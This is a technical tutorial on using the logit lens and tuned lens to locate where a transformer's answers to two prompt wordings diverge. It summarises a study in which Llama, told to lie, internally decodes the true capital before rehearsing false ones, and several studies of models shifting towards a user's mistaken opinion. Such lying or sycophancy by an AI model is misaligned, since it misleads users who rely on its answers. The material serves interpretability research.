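# Logit-lens disagreement: comparing a transformer's layer-by-layer answers to two prompts

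## What the logit lens reads and what is being compared

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about thirty in a mid-sized model, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion after earlier layers too, such as layer 5 or layer 20, to get a provisional prediction from each. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's model GPT-2.

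Models sometimes answer a question differently when someone rewords it or adds a remark. Logit-lens disagreement is an attempt to find where in the computation this difference arises, which the final answers don't show. A researcher runs the model on both versions of the prompt, decodes every layer in each run, and looks for the layer at which the decoded answers start to differ.

### From text to a prediction

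The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts use the lens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each input token as a vector of 1600 numbers.

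The layers then modify these vectors. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The model adds the output of both to the existing vector. The hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model holds for one token position after that layer, and the residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds. The logit lens depends on this additive structure.

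After the last layer, two steps produce the output. The final normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size; depending on the model this is an operation called LayerNorm or a simpler one called RMSNorm. The unembedding matrix then converts the rescaled vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

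$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter to the result, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. If the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by 2, then "A" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "B", whatever the other fifty thousand tokens are doing.

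A transformer makes such a prediction at every position of its input, even where the next token is already known. This surprises newcomers, because a chat window shows only the finished reply. It confused the participants in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before building their tool. For a question with a one-letter answer, the prediction of interest is the one made at the last input token, called the decision token, because it determines the first token of the answer.

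### Deriving the lens

The clearest derivation comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for whatever layer $\ell$ computes and adds. (Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) One step through the network is then

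$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$$

The next layer adds its own update to this, and so on up to the last layer, $L$. Substituting each step into the one after it gives the final logits in terms of any earlier hidden state:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\left[\,h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\right] W_U$$

Here $\text{Norm}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The bracket always contains the same vector, the final hidden state. The formula merely splits it into the part that had accumulated by layer $\ell$ and the part that the later layers contributed. The logit lens sets the second part to zero:

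$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,h_\ell\,]\, W_U$$

At the last layer there are no later updates to drop, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. Comparing the two is an easy way to check the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, reports running this check on every prompt.

The lens is usually said to show what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, for instance in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but ordinary training scores only the final output, so layer 12 need not keep its vector in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. The lens also sets the later layers' contributions to zero. Belrose and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary, because a network can come to rely on the average of what those layers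 add, and they propose a "tuned lens" that learns a correction for each layer.

The derivation also needs a pre-LayerNorm transformer, in which each layer normalises its own input but not the running sum. Most leading models use this design. In the older design, the model normalises the sum itself after each addition, so the final state no longer splits as neatly into earlier and later parts.

### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

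None of this guarantees that the readings will make sense to a person, but nostalgebraist found in the 2020 post that they often did. Nostalgebraist gave the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the lens's top token at each layer and position. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses that the last layers refined. Some positions skipped one of these stages.

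The wrong intermediate guesses were often sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" at some intermediate layers. The correct continuation was "billion", but the model's final output was a comma, so an intermediate guess can be closer to the truth than the final one. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token was usually among the leading candidates, though not always first.

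*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) later found a broadly similar pattern in newer models. The study applied the tuned lens to GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as they predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top guesses came from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer, so the early readings are mostly provisional. The lens itself may produce part of this pattern. It is trained to match the final output, and when the hidden state holds little information, predicting common words gives the best match. The paper reports control experiments to address this concern.

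In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the lens's predictions do not improve steadily across layers. He gave GPT-2 a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and soon afterwards begins the same phrase again, so that "plasma" is the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked "plasma" poorly until the very last layers. The information may have stayed at the position of the first "plasma" until attention retrieved it late, or it may have been in the hidden state at the predicting position in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. Nostalgebraist leaned towards late retrieval, and found that the first "plasma" left an unusually strong trace at its own position. But the lens reading at the predicting position looks the same in both cases, so the layer where an answer first appears in the lens may not be the layer where the information reached that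 position.

Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and still have intermediate vectors that the lens decodes as gibberish. Each layer would rotate the vector in some arbitrary way, and the next layer would allow for the rotation. He offered two reasons why trained transformers don't do this. First, the residual connection makes each layer add to the vector it receives, so leaving the vector alone is easy to learn, and the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Second, weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights during training, so one large change is penalised more than many small changes that add up to the same size. A change of size 1 made in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of size 0.1 add 0.01 each, or 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours a network that changes its prediction a little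 at every layer.

This explanation is plausible, but nostalgebraist wasn't fully satisfied with it. If layers change things gradually, he expected the early layers to decode to something close to the input token and only later drift towards the output. Instead, he saw an abrupt change after the first layer, and the readings from then on almost never resembled the input. Commenters on the post then noted that his measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, depends on which distribution comes first and is not a true distance. When he compared each layer with the input instead of the output, the jump was still there but much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about fifty thousand. The two reasons also don't guarantee that the lens works, since it gives poor readings on several other model families, including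 GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT.

Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to signal that the method is one way of extracting information from the hidden states, which he assumed contain more than any list of token scores would reveal. Lincroft and colleagues add that a token can rank first at layer 10 and be overwritten later. A student in their workshop gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several layers, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". One prompt proves little about stereotypes in the model, but it shows that a token can rank highly in the middle layers and be absent from the answer.

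In the same post, nostalgebraist wrote that the lens concerns what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, putting the word in quotation marks. People have used the word when discussing the method ever since. Some later authors keep the quotation marks, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes lens readings as an "evolution of belief" with no marks around "belief". Whether a decoded token should be called a belief is a separate question from how to compute the token.

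### One question in two wordings

Suppose a prompt asks a model to act as a website moderator. It describes a post, lists two options (A to censor the post, B to leave it up), and ends with an instruction to output only the label of one option. The changed prompt replaces the base prompt's phrase "a post with harmful ideology" with "a post unsafe for people". This rewording is an example from *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models keep to their decisions when a description shifts its emphasis but the facts stay the same.

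The comparison takes two runs of the model. In the first, on the base prompt, the researcher saves the hidden state at the decision token after every layer, passes each one through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and records the logits of "A" and "B", or the whole distribution. The researcher then does the same with the changed prompt. A model with 32 layers yields 32 pairs of readings. A disagreement curve plots any measure of the difference between the two readings in each pair against depth.

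Both prompts end with the same instruction, so the decision token is the same in both runs, and its vector before the first layer is identical (unless the prompts differ in length and the model, like GPT-2, adds a position vector). Any later difference at that position must have arrived through attention from the part of the text where the wordings diverge. At the last layer, the lens matches the model's output, so if the top decoded token is "A" in one run and "B" in the other, the model's most probable answer has changed, which is called a flip. At earlier layers, the decoded answers may differ and later agree, or agree until almost the last layer and then differ.

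Papers that make this comparison measure "disagreement" in different ways. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed "$5" to "5 dollars" in school mathematics problems, made similar edits, and recorded the first layer at which the two prompts' top tokens differ. It also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, between the full distributions. Hwang and colleagues measured how far the framing moves the model's preference between the two options, and separately looked at which tokens in the whole vocabulary dominate the decoded shifts. In one model, for instance, framing that stressed the short or long term brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly".

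The choice matters most in the early layers. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid labels rise to the top of the ranking during the first half of the network, and that the model chooses among them in the second half. Before the labels reach the top, the top tokens in the two runs could be any common words, and a difference between them has little to do with the answer.

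Even in the late layers, two statistics can differ on where the model's answers to two prompts separate. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared plain exam questions with the same questions preceded by a user's mistaken opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"). They tracked the relative scores of the answer options and, separately, the KL divergence between the full distributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores turned towards the user's answer at about layer 19, while the KL divergence peaked around layer 23.

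## Choosing the two prompts and the decision token

Whichever statistic a researcher plots, the curve reflects every difference between the two prompts, so attributing it to one factor requires changing only that factor. Adding "I believe the right answer is B" to an exam question introduces an opinion, but it also lengthens the prompt and repeats the letter "B", which a model might favour simply because it has just appeared. A better base prompt would have a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, such as one that mentions B without endorsing it.

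The two prompts should end with the same words, so any change should come earlier. Hwang and colleagues reworded the scenario or the options and left the final instruction unchanged. In a chat model, both prompts also need the same chat template, a fixed set of markers that software adds around each message to show where a turn begins and who is speaking. The template ends with the markers that open the model's turn, so the decision token is often a marker or a line break rather than a word the researcher typed.

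Ending both prompts with the same words also helps test the code. If the vectors saved before the first layer differ, the code is probably reading the wrong position, unless the model adds position vectors.

The usual mistake is to read the hidden states one position too late. Text-generation software can return hidden states for the model's output as well as the prompt, so it is easy to pick the position that holds the answer instead of the one before it. At the answer's position, the model is predicting what comes next, so the last layer's top token is a full stop or an end-of-turn marker. If the model answered "A" to one prompt and "B" to the other, the curve also shows a difference before the first layer, where there should be none. This difference doesn't appear if both answers were the same. Checking that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer doesn't catch the mistake,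 because the two also match at the wrong position.

### Getting the answer into one token

The lens scores single tokens, so the comparison is simplest when the model must choose between labels such as "A" and "B". Each label still has two possible tokens, one with a leading space and one without. In Llama 3.1, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space. If the researcher types a space after the colon, that space becomes its own token and the bare letter comes next.

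Published evaluations use both conventions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on 15 open-weight models and found that all 15 did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 fields, when the space was part of the letter's token. Most of the gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 61.5% to 63.9%. But on another dataset, HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 percentage points. Whether that model or Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first on MMLU also depended on the convention.

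For a lens study, the worse mistake is to mix the conventions by ending the prompt at the colon and then reading the bare letters. Both labels then get low scores in both runs, while the last layer's top token is the spaced version of one of them. The difference between two low scores can still look reasonable, so this fault is easy to miss unless the researcher prints the top tokens. Hwang and colleagues avoided it by adding together the probabilities of the bare and spaced versions of each label. (Someone working with logits has to exponentiate them before adding.)

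*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, also puts a space before each label in the list of options, so that the label is the same token in the list and in the answer. This may not improve accuracy. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3% with the spaces and 63.9% without them.

The Llama 3.1 tokeniser splits a space and a digit into two tokens, so every numbered answer after "Answer:" begins with the same space token. That first token can't distinguish option 1 from option 2, so the reading has to come after it.

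Options written out in words can collide in the same way. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", then showed them contrary evidence and asked again. In both the Qwen and the Llama tokeniser, the two extreme ratings begin with the same token, "Strongly". A model could reverse its view completely and the first-token probabilities would not move. Qi and Lerman therefore also read the next position:

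$$P(\text{Strongly Agree}) = P(\text{Strongly}) \times P(\text{Agree} \mid \text{Strongly})$$

Suppose "Strongly" has a probability of 0.6, and the next word is "Disagree" with probability 0.95 or "Agree" with probability 0.05. "Strongly Disagree" then gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and "Strongly Agree" gets 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Qi and Lerman rescaled these two products and the other five ratings' probabilities so that all seven sum to 1.

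The repair may be incomplete. "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree" also start with the same word, yet the published procedure counts them among the five ratings that share no token. If the code read both from "Somewhat", a model certain of one would appear evenly split between the two. Qi and Lerman measured uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one rating has all the probability and 1 when all seven are equally likely. An even split between two of the seven gives $1/\log_2 7$, or 0.356. They report that the measure rarely falls below about 0.35, and attribute this to leftover probability on the other ratings. A double-counted token would produce almost exactly that floor. They also describe Llama's entropy on several claims as near zero, which fits a fault affecting only some ratings better than a general floor. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is a good reason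 to check the token numbers.

The repair also works poorly with the lens. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct for the model's final output, but at layer 15, for example, the lens readings at two neighbouring positions come from unfinished computations and may not fit together as two steps of one prediction. It is simpler to give each rating a letter and ask for the letter.

A valid label at the start of a reply isn't always the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the valid label "A" but the answer is C. In other cases the most probable first token isn't a label. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with the text that instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found that the readings often didn't match it, especially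 where the model was likely to refuse. The paper tested models from 2024, but the check is easy to repeat by letting the model reply freely to a sample of the prompts and comparing its replies with the first-token answers.

If they don't match, a forced-answer suffix can help. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is", and uses the last token of that phrase as the decision token, where the lens is read. The next token then almost has to be a label. The suffix must be the same in both runs. Its drawback is that a model that would have refused or asked for clarification now produces a label.

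### Swapped labels and paraphrases

Models often favour one answer label regardless of which answer it stands for. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied how to make models less inclined to agree with a user's stated opinion, and found that Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A. They countered it by showing each of 300 questions twice, once with the two answers swapped. A model that always chose A would then agree with the user in exactly half of the 600 cases, whereas Gemma agreed in 59.7%.

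The same trick separates the label from the content in a lens reading. Call the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" the option gap, and suppose it is the sum of a fixed bias towards the first label, $b$, and a preference $s$ for the answer that originally stood there. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $s$ but leaves $b$ alone:

$$g_{\text{original}} = b + s, \qquad g_{\text{swapped}} = b - s$$

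The preference $s$ is half the difference between the two gaps, and the bias $b$ is half their sum. If the gaps are 3.5 and 2.5, the bias is 3 and the preference is only 0.5, so the model answers "A" both times mostly because of the label.

Now suppose the changed prompt moves $s$ from 0.5 to −1.5, so that the model prefers the other answer. The gap falls from 3.5 to 1.5 in the original order and rises from 2.5 to 4.5 in the swapped order. The final answer is "A" in all four runs, so we would miss the change if we only counted flips or compared top tokens. But the gap shifts by 2 in each order, in opposite directions. The bias cancels out of this shift as long as it is the same under both prompts.

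That condition can fail, most obviously when the changed prompt names a letter. The failure shows up in the swapped copy, because the shifts in the two orders are no longer mirror images. Any letter in the prompt has to change along with the options, so "I believe the right answer is B" becomes "I believe the right answer is A" in the swapped version. Hwang and colleagues added a swapped copy of every item in their framing benchmark, which doubled it from 24,070 items to 48,140.

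Another common problem, which swapping does not fix, is that models react to almost any change of wording. A study of framing, politeness or user opinion therefore needs a second set of pairs in which the wording changes but the factor under study does not. Hwang and colleagues made theirs by back-translation, translating text into another language and back again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer 17.4% of the time when they described options more vividly, and 18.5% of the time when they only paraphrased. Without the paraphrases, the 17.4% could be mistaken for a substantial effect of vividness.

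Hwang and colleagues applied this baseline to final answers. A lens study needs it at every layer, because hidden states also differ between paraphrases, possibly more at some layers than at others. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the real change does, and in the same part of the prompt. With both controls, one question takes six runs, because the base prompt, the changed prompt and the paraphrase are each run in two orders.

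### Answers decoded before the decision token

The procedure so far assumes that the decision token is the right place to look. The clearest evidence against relying on it alone is in *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025). They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with a one-word lie, then asked for the capital of Australia. They applied the logit lens to every position from the question mark onwards, including the template markers that follow it.

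At the question mark, late layers decoded to "Canberra", the true answer, with high confidence. Two positions later, at the marker that opens the header of the model's turn, they decoded to several candidate lies, including "Sydney", "Perth" and "New York". At the last position the model settled on "Melbourne". None of the earlier guesses reached the output; at each template position, the last layer switched to the next piece of the template, which the model has to predict there.

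Finding an answer at a template marker is not in itself a sign of deception. Huan and colleagues saw the answer appear early in the late layers and vanish at the last one, both when the model lied and when it told the truth. They call the pattern in lies rehearsal, because it looks like the model is testing possible lies.

Their stronger evidence comes from interventions in which they set the output of the multilayer perceptrons at the template positions to zero, five layers at a time, over 200 prompts. Doing this anywhere in roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same intervention had far less effect when the instruction was to answer truthfully. They also blocked attention in the same way and found that the template positions receive information about the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and about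 the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last position receives the result at around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern at somewhat later layers.

Zeroing puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and this may cause some of the damage. The comparison with truthful answers makes this less of a worry, though lying could simply be easier to disrupt than answering truthfully. If the account is roughly right, a curve drawn only at the decision token would show the two runs separating at about layer 13, even though the difference had formed earlier at neighbouring positions.

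The remedy is to decode all the closing positions that the two prompts share. The prompts may differ in length, so the researcher aligns them by counting back from the end. This gives a grid of layers by positions instead of a single curve. At the last layer, only the decision token's column decodes to the answer. In the other columns, both runs end on the same template marker, so their agreement at that layer doesn't show whether they agree on the answer, and any disagreement about it has to appear in earlier layers.

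### When the model reasons first

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. The two runs then share text only up to the first word where their reasoning differs, and each has a long passage of its own by the time the model answers. A difference at the decision token therefore reflects both the prompt and the generated reasoning. If one passage ends with "so it must be B", the lens may decode "B" early because the model is copying it from that passage. With random sampling, even two runs on the same prompt can differ in this way.

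*Mind the Gap* hints that written reasoning does much to settle the answer. After Llama 3.1 8B had reasoned step by step, including the preceding space in the answer letter's token no longer made a significant difference to accuracy (70.1% with the space, 69.6% without). The paper attributes this to the answer being easier to extract once the reasoning is written out.

One way to avoid the problem is to prevent the reasoning. Qi and Lerman turned off the "thinking" mode of Qwen3.5-9B to get its first response to the contrary evidence. They also asked for replies in JSON, a structured format with named fields, and put the rating before the explanation. They read the probabilities immediately after the opening quotation mark of the rating field. A forced-answer suffix also makes the model answer before it can reason.

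This is only a partial remedy, because an answer given at once can differ from one given after reasoning. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% when it answered directly and 70.1% when it reasoned first. The two answers must therefore have differed on at least 6% of the questions, and probably on more, since reasoning would also have turned some right answers wrong. A curve from forced answers describes the direct answer and may be a poor guide to the reasoned one.

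A researcher who needs the reasoned answer can instead take the reasoning that one prompt produced, paste it after both prompts, add the suffix and compare the layers as before, then repeat the comparison with the other prompt's reasoning. Because the reasoning is the same within each comparison, any remaining difference comes from the prompts. But this method misses any effect a prompt has by changing the reasoning, which could easily be the larger part of its effect.

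## Decoding each layer: normalisation and the choice of lens

The researcher runs the model on each prompt and saves the hidden state at the decision token after every layer. A model with 32 layers usually yields 33 vectors per run, because most software also returns the vector from before the first layer. Papers number these vectors differently. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives the number 0 to the vector before the first layer, so a 12-layer model ends at number 12. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) numbers the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small from 0 to 11. For a 12-layer model, "layer 11" is therefore the last layer in *Darkness Visible* but the second-to-last in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

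### From a saved vector to an option gap

The code passes each saved vector through the final normalisation. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the typical size of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\gamma$ is a list of learned weights, one per entry, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. GPT-2's LayerNorm does almost the same, but it first subtracts the average entry and then adds a learned constant vector at the end.

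The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, and the option gap needs only two of its columns. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the columns for "A" and "B", the gap is

$$g = \text{RMSNorm}(h) \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

Chlenski and colleagues use this form because the softmax denominator cancels out. It also shows that the gap depends only on how far the normalised vector extends along a single direction, the one that separates "A" from "B". A change to the hidden state at right angles to that direction can affect the gap only by changing the divisor in RMSNorm.

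At the last layer, the result should match the model's real output. The match is seldom exact because researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Chlenski and colleagues computed the same option gap in two equivalent ways at every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the two results differed by up to 0.096. A gap shift (the option gap under the changed prompt minus the option gap under the base prompt) of less than about 0.1 could therefore be partly rounding error. This is a concern throughout the first half of the network, where the median change in the gap was only about 0.05 to 0.1 when Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence from a prompt.

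The last-layer check can also mislead, because some software libraries return the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied. If the researcher's code omits normalisation, the last layer still matches the output perfectly, but every earlier layer's reading is wrong. If the code normalises every vector, it applies the weights $\gamma$ twice at the last layer and fails the check, even though its other readings are right. Saving the last layer's raw output before the library normalises it avoids both problems.

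### What goes wrong without normalisation

Suppose a hidden state has just two entries, (3, 4), and $u_A - u_B$ is (−1, 1). Without normalisation, the option gap is 1, which makes "A" 2.7 times as probable as "B". If the vector were ten times longer in the same direction, (30, 40), the gap would be 10 and "A" would be about 22,000 times as probable as "B". RMSNorm (with all the weights $\gamma$ equal to 1) turns both vectors into (0.85, 1.13), so the gap is 0.28 in both cases.

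This matters because hidden states tend to get longer with depth, as each layer adds to the running sum. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far, the length after $k$ layers would be $\sqrt{k}$, and the hidden state would be twice as long after layer 36 as after layer 9. In a real model, updates that point the same way as the existing sum lengthen it faster, and updates that cancel earlier ones shorten it. Belrose and colleagues needed to control for varying lengths when they compared the layers of Pythia 12B, so they used a similarity measure that length doesn't affect.

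Suppose the hidden states in the two runs point in slightly different directions at layer 9 and keep those directions up to layer 36. Without normalisation, the gap shift doubles between the two layers. On a disagreement curve, this would look like an effect that builds up through the network, although the later layers have added nothing to it.

Code that leaves out only the division still finds the right top token, because dividing every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the logits. Skipping the whole normalisation step can change the order, because it also leaves out the weights $\gamma$ and, in GPT-2, the subtraction and the added constant. Both errors make the probabilities wrong, along with any divergence computed from them.

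Normalisation has a side effect of its own in a two-prompt comparison, because the two runs have different divisors. Write $h$ and $h'$ for the hidden states under the base and changed prompts, $f(h)$ for the divisor, and $v$ for $u_A - u_B$ with the weights $\gamma$ multiplied in. The gap shift then splits into two terms:

$$g' - g = \frac{(h' - h)\cdot v}{f(h)} + h'\cdot v\left(\frac{1}{f(h')} - \frac{1}{f(h)}\right)$$

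The direct term on the left is the effect that the change in the hidden state would have if both runs used the base run's divisor. The rescaling term on the right corrects for the changed run's actual divisor. If $h'$ is $h$ made 10% longer and the base gap is 2, the direct term is 0.2 and the rescaling term is −0.2, so the gap shift is zero, as it should be.

Chlenski and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and measured both terms at the last layer. They removed sentences one at a time from BoolQ prompts, which pair a short passage with a true-or-false question. The rescaling term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term, depending on the model, and opposed the direct term in about half of the cases. So rescaling adds some noise to the comparison of a single pair of prompts but probably doesn't bias an average over many pairs. The proportions could be different at earlier layers.

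### Where the logit lens misreads

The logit lens can misread a hidden state even when the code is correct. The most widely cited figures come from Belrose and colleagues (2023) and concern models that are now old. The lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B for a passage from a well-known abstract, even in a more generous version that runs the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it.

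They also found that the lens is biased. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's real output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the tokens the model predicts get, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have; at 5 bits, they get a thirty-second. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of two different models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, was 0.0068 bits.

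It would be tempting to put this down to the computation being unfinished at those layers. But an unfinished prediction need not be biased. A layer that held no information about the sentence could still predict each word at its usual frequency, and the two averages would match. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens favours some tokens over others for reasons unrelated to the text. (Belrose and colleagues also use this result to argue against treating the layers as successive beliefs.)

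The lens failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next token.

These faults affect a comparison of two prompts differently. A constant tilt towards "A" at layer 12 is present in both runs, so it cancels in the gap shift. Echoing is worse for top-1 disagreement, which occurs when the two runs have different top tokens at a layer. Both prompts end with the same decision token, so a lens that echoes its input gives the same top token in both runs, and the disagreement is zero whatever else the hidden states contain. A strong bias can have the same effect by putting one irrelevant token first in both runs. It can also leave the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence small despite a difference between the runs, since both measures depend mostly on high-probability tokens.

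More recent measurements show a milder version of the problem. Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and used both the logit lens and the tuned lens to record how often each layer's top token was correct.

| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

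In the middle layers of GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens first became known for working well, a corrected lens decodes the right word nearly twice as often as the logit lens does. The logit lens therefore understates how much those layers encode about the right word. The difference shrinks from layer 7 onwards and is gone at the last layer.

Chlenski and colleagues tested newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, on 500 BoolQ prompts. In all five, the median KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the model's final one fell below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers. Later layers may still be changing the prediction, so the higher divergence in earlier layers doesn't by itself mean the lens is decoding them incorrectly.

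Their two-run comparisons are more informative. Deleting a sentence changed the normalised hidden state substantially within the first tenth of the network, and the difference then stayed roughly the same size. The component of this difference along the direction that separates the two answers stayed tiny for the first half of the network and grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of the layers. The hidden states therefore differ long before the logit lens shows a difference in the answer. As with nostalgebraist's "plasma" example, the answer may emerge late, or it may be present earlier in a form the logit lens can't decode. This ambiguity is the main reason to try another lens.

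### The tuned lens

The tuned lens inserts a learned correction between the hidden state and the logit lens. The documentation of the software package, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, gives the reason: from one layer to the next, a model may rotate, stretch or shift the vectors that carry its information. The correction is an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$, which can undo a rotation or a stretch, and a vector $b_\ell$, which can undo a shift:

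$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix and vector. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only these, to make the decoded distribution match the model's final output $p_{\text{final}}$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

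The correction is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, rather than the word that comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the correction for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

The logit lens arbitrarily sets the later layers' contributions to zero. If those layers add roughly the same thing to every hidden state, the vector $b_\ell$ can supply it. The matrix addresses a gradual change in how the layers represent information. Belrose and colleagues found that the patterns of variation in Pythia 12B's hidden states are less similar between layers that are further apart. A few entries of the hidden state also vary far more than the rest, but only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4.

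Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, a small amount compared with training the model itself. The trained lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, though somewhat less well.

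A lens trained on a base model can also work on a chat model derived from it. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The two lenses decoded Vicuna about equally well on a set of chat conversations, and on general text the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This is convenient because most studies of framing or social pressure use chat models. However, Vicuna dates from 2023, and recent chat models go through much heavier training after the base stage, so the result may not hold for them and would need checking.

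Chlenski and colleagues tested how much the choice of lens affects a comparison between two runs in a side experiment. They trained tuned lenses on BoolQ and recomputed their layer-by-layer results on 100 other prompts, with 569 deletions. They saw no sign in the resulting curves that the choice of lens had much effect on their conclusions. They call the result exploratory because they trained each lens only once and tested only some of the layers. Their conclusions were also about whether different models respond alike to a deletion, and these could hold even if changing the lens altered the size or timing of the response within each model.

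The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the model's output, so it will use anything in the hidden state that helps, including clues that the model has not yet turned into an answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. One of their prompts requires Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", but until 58% of the way through it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

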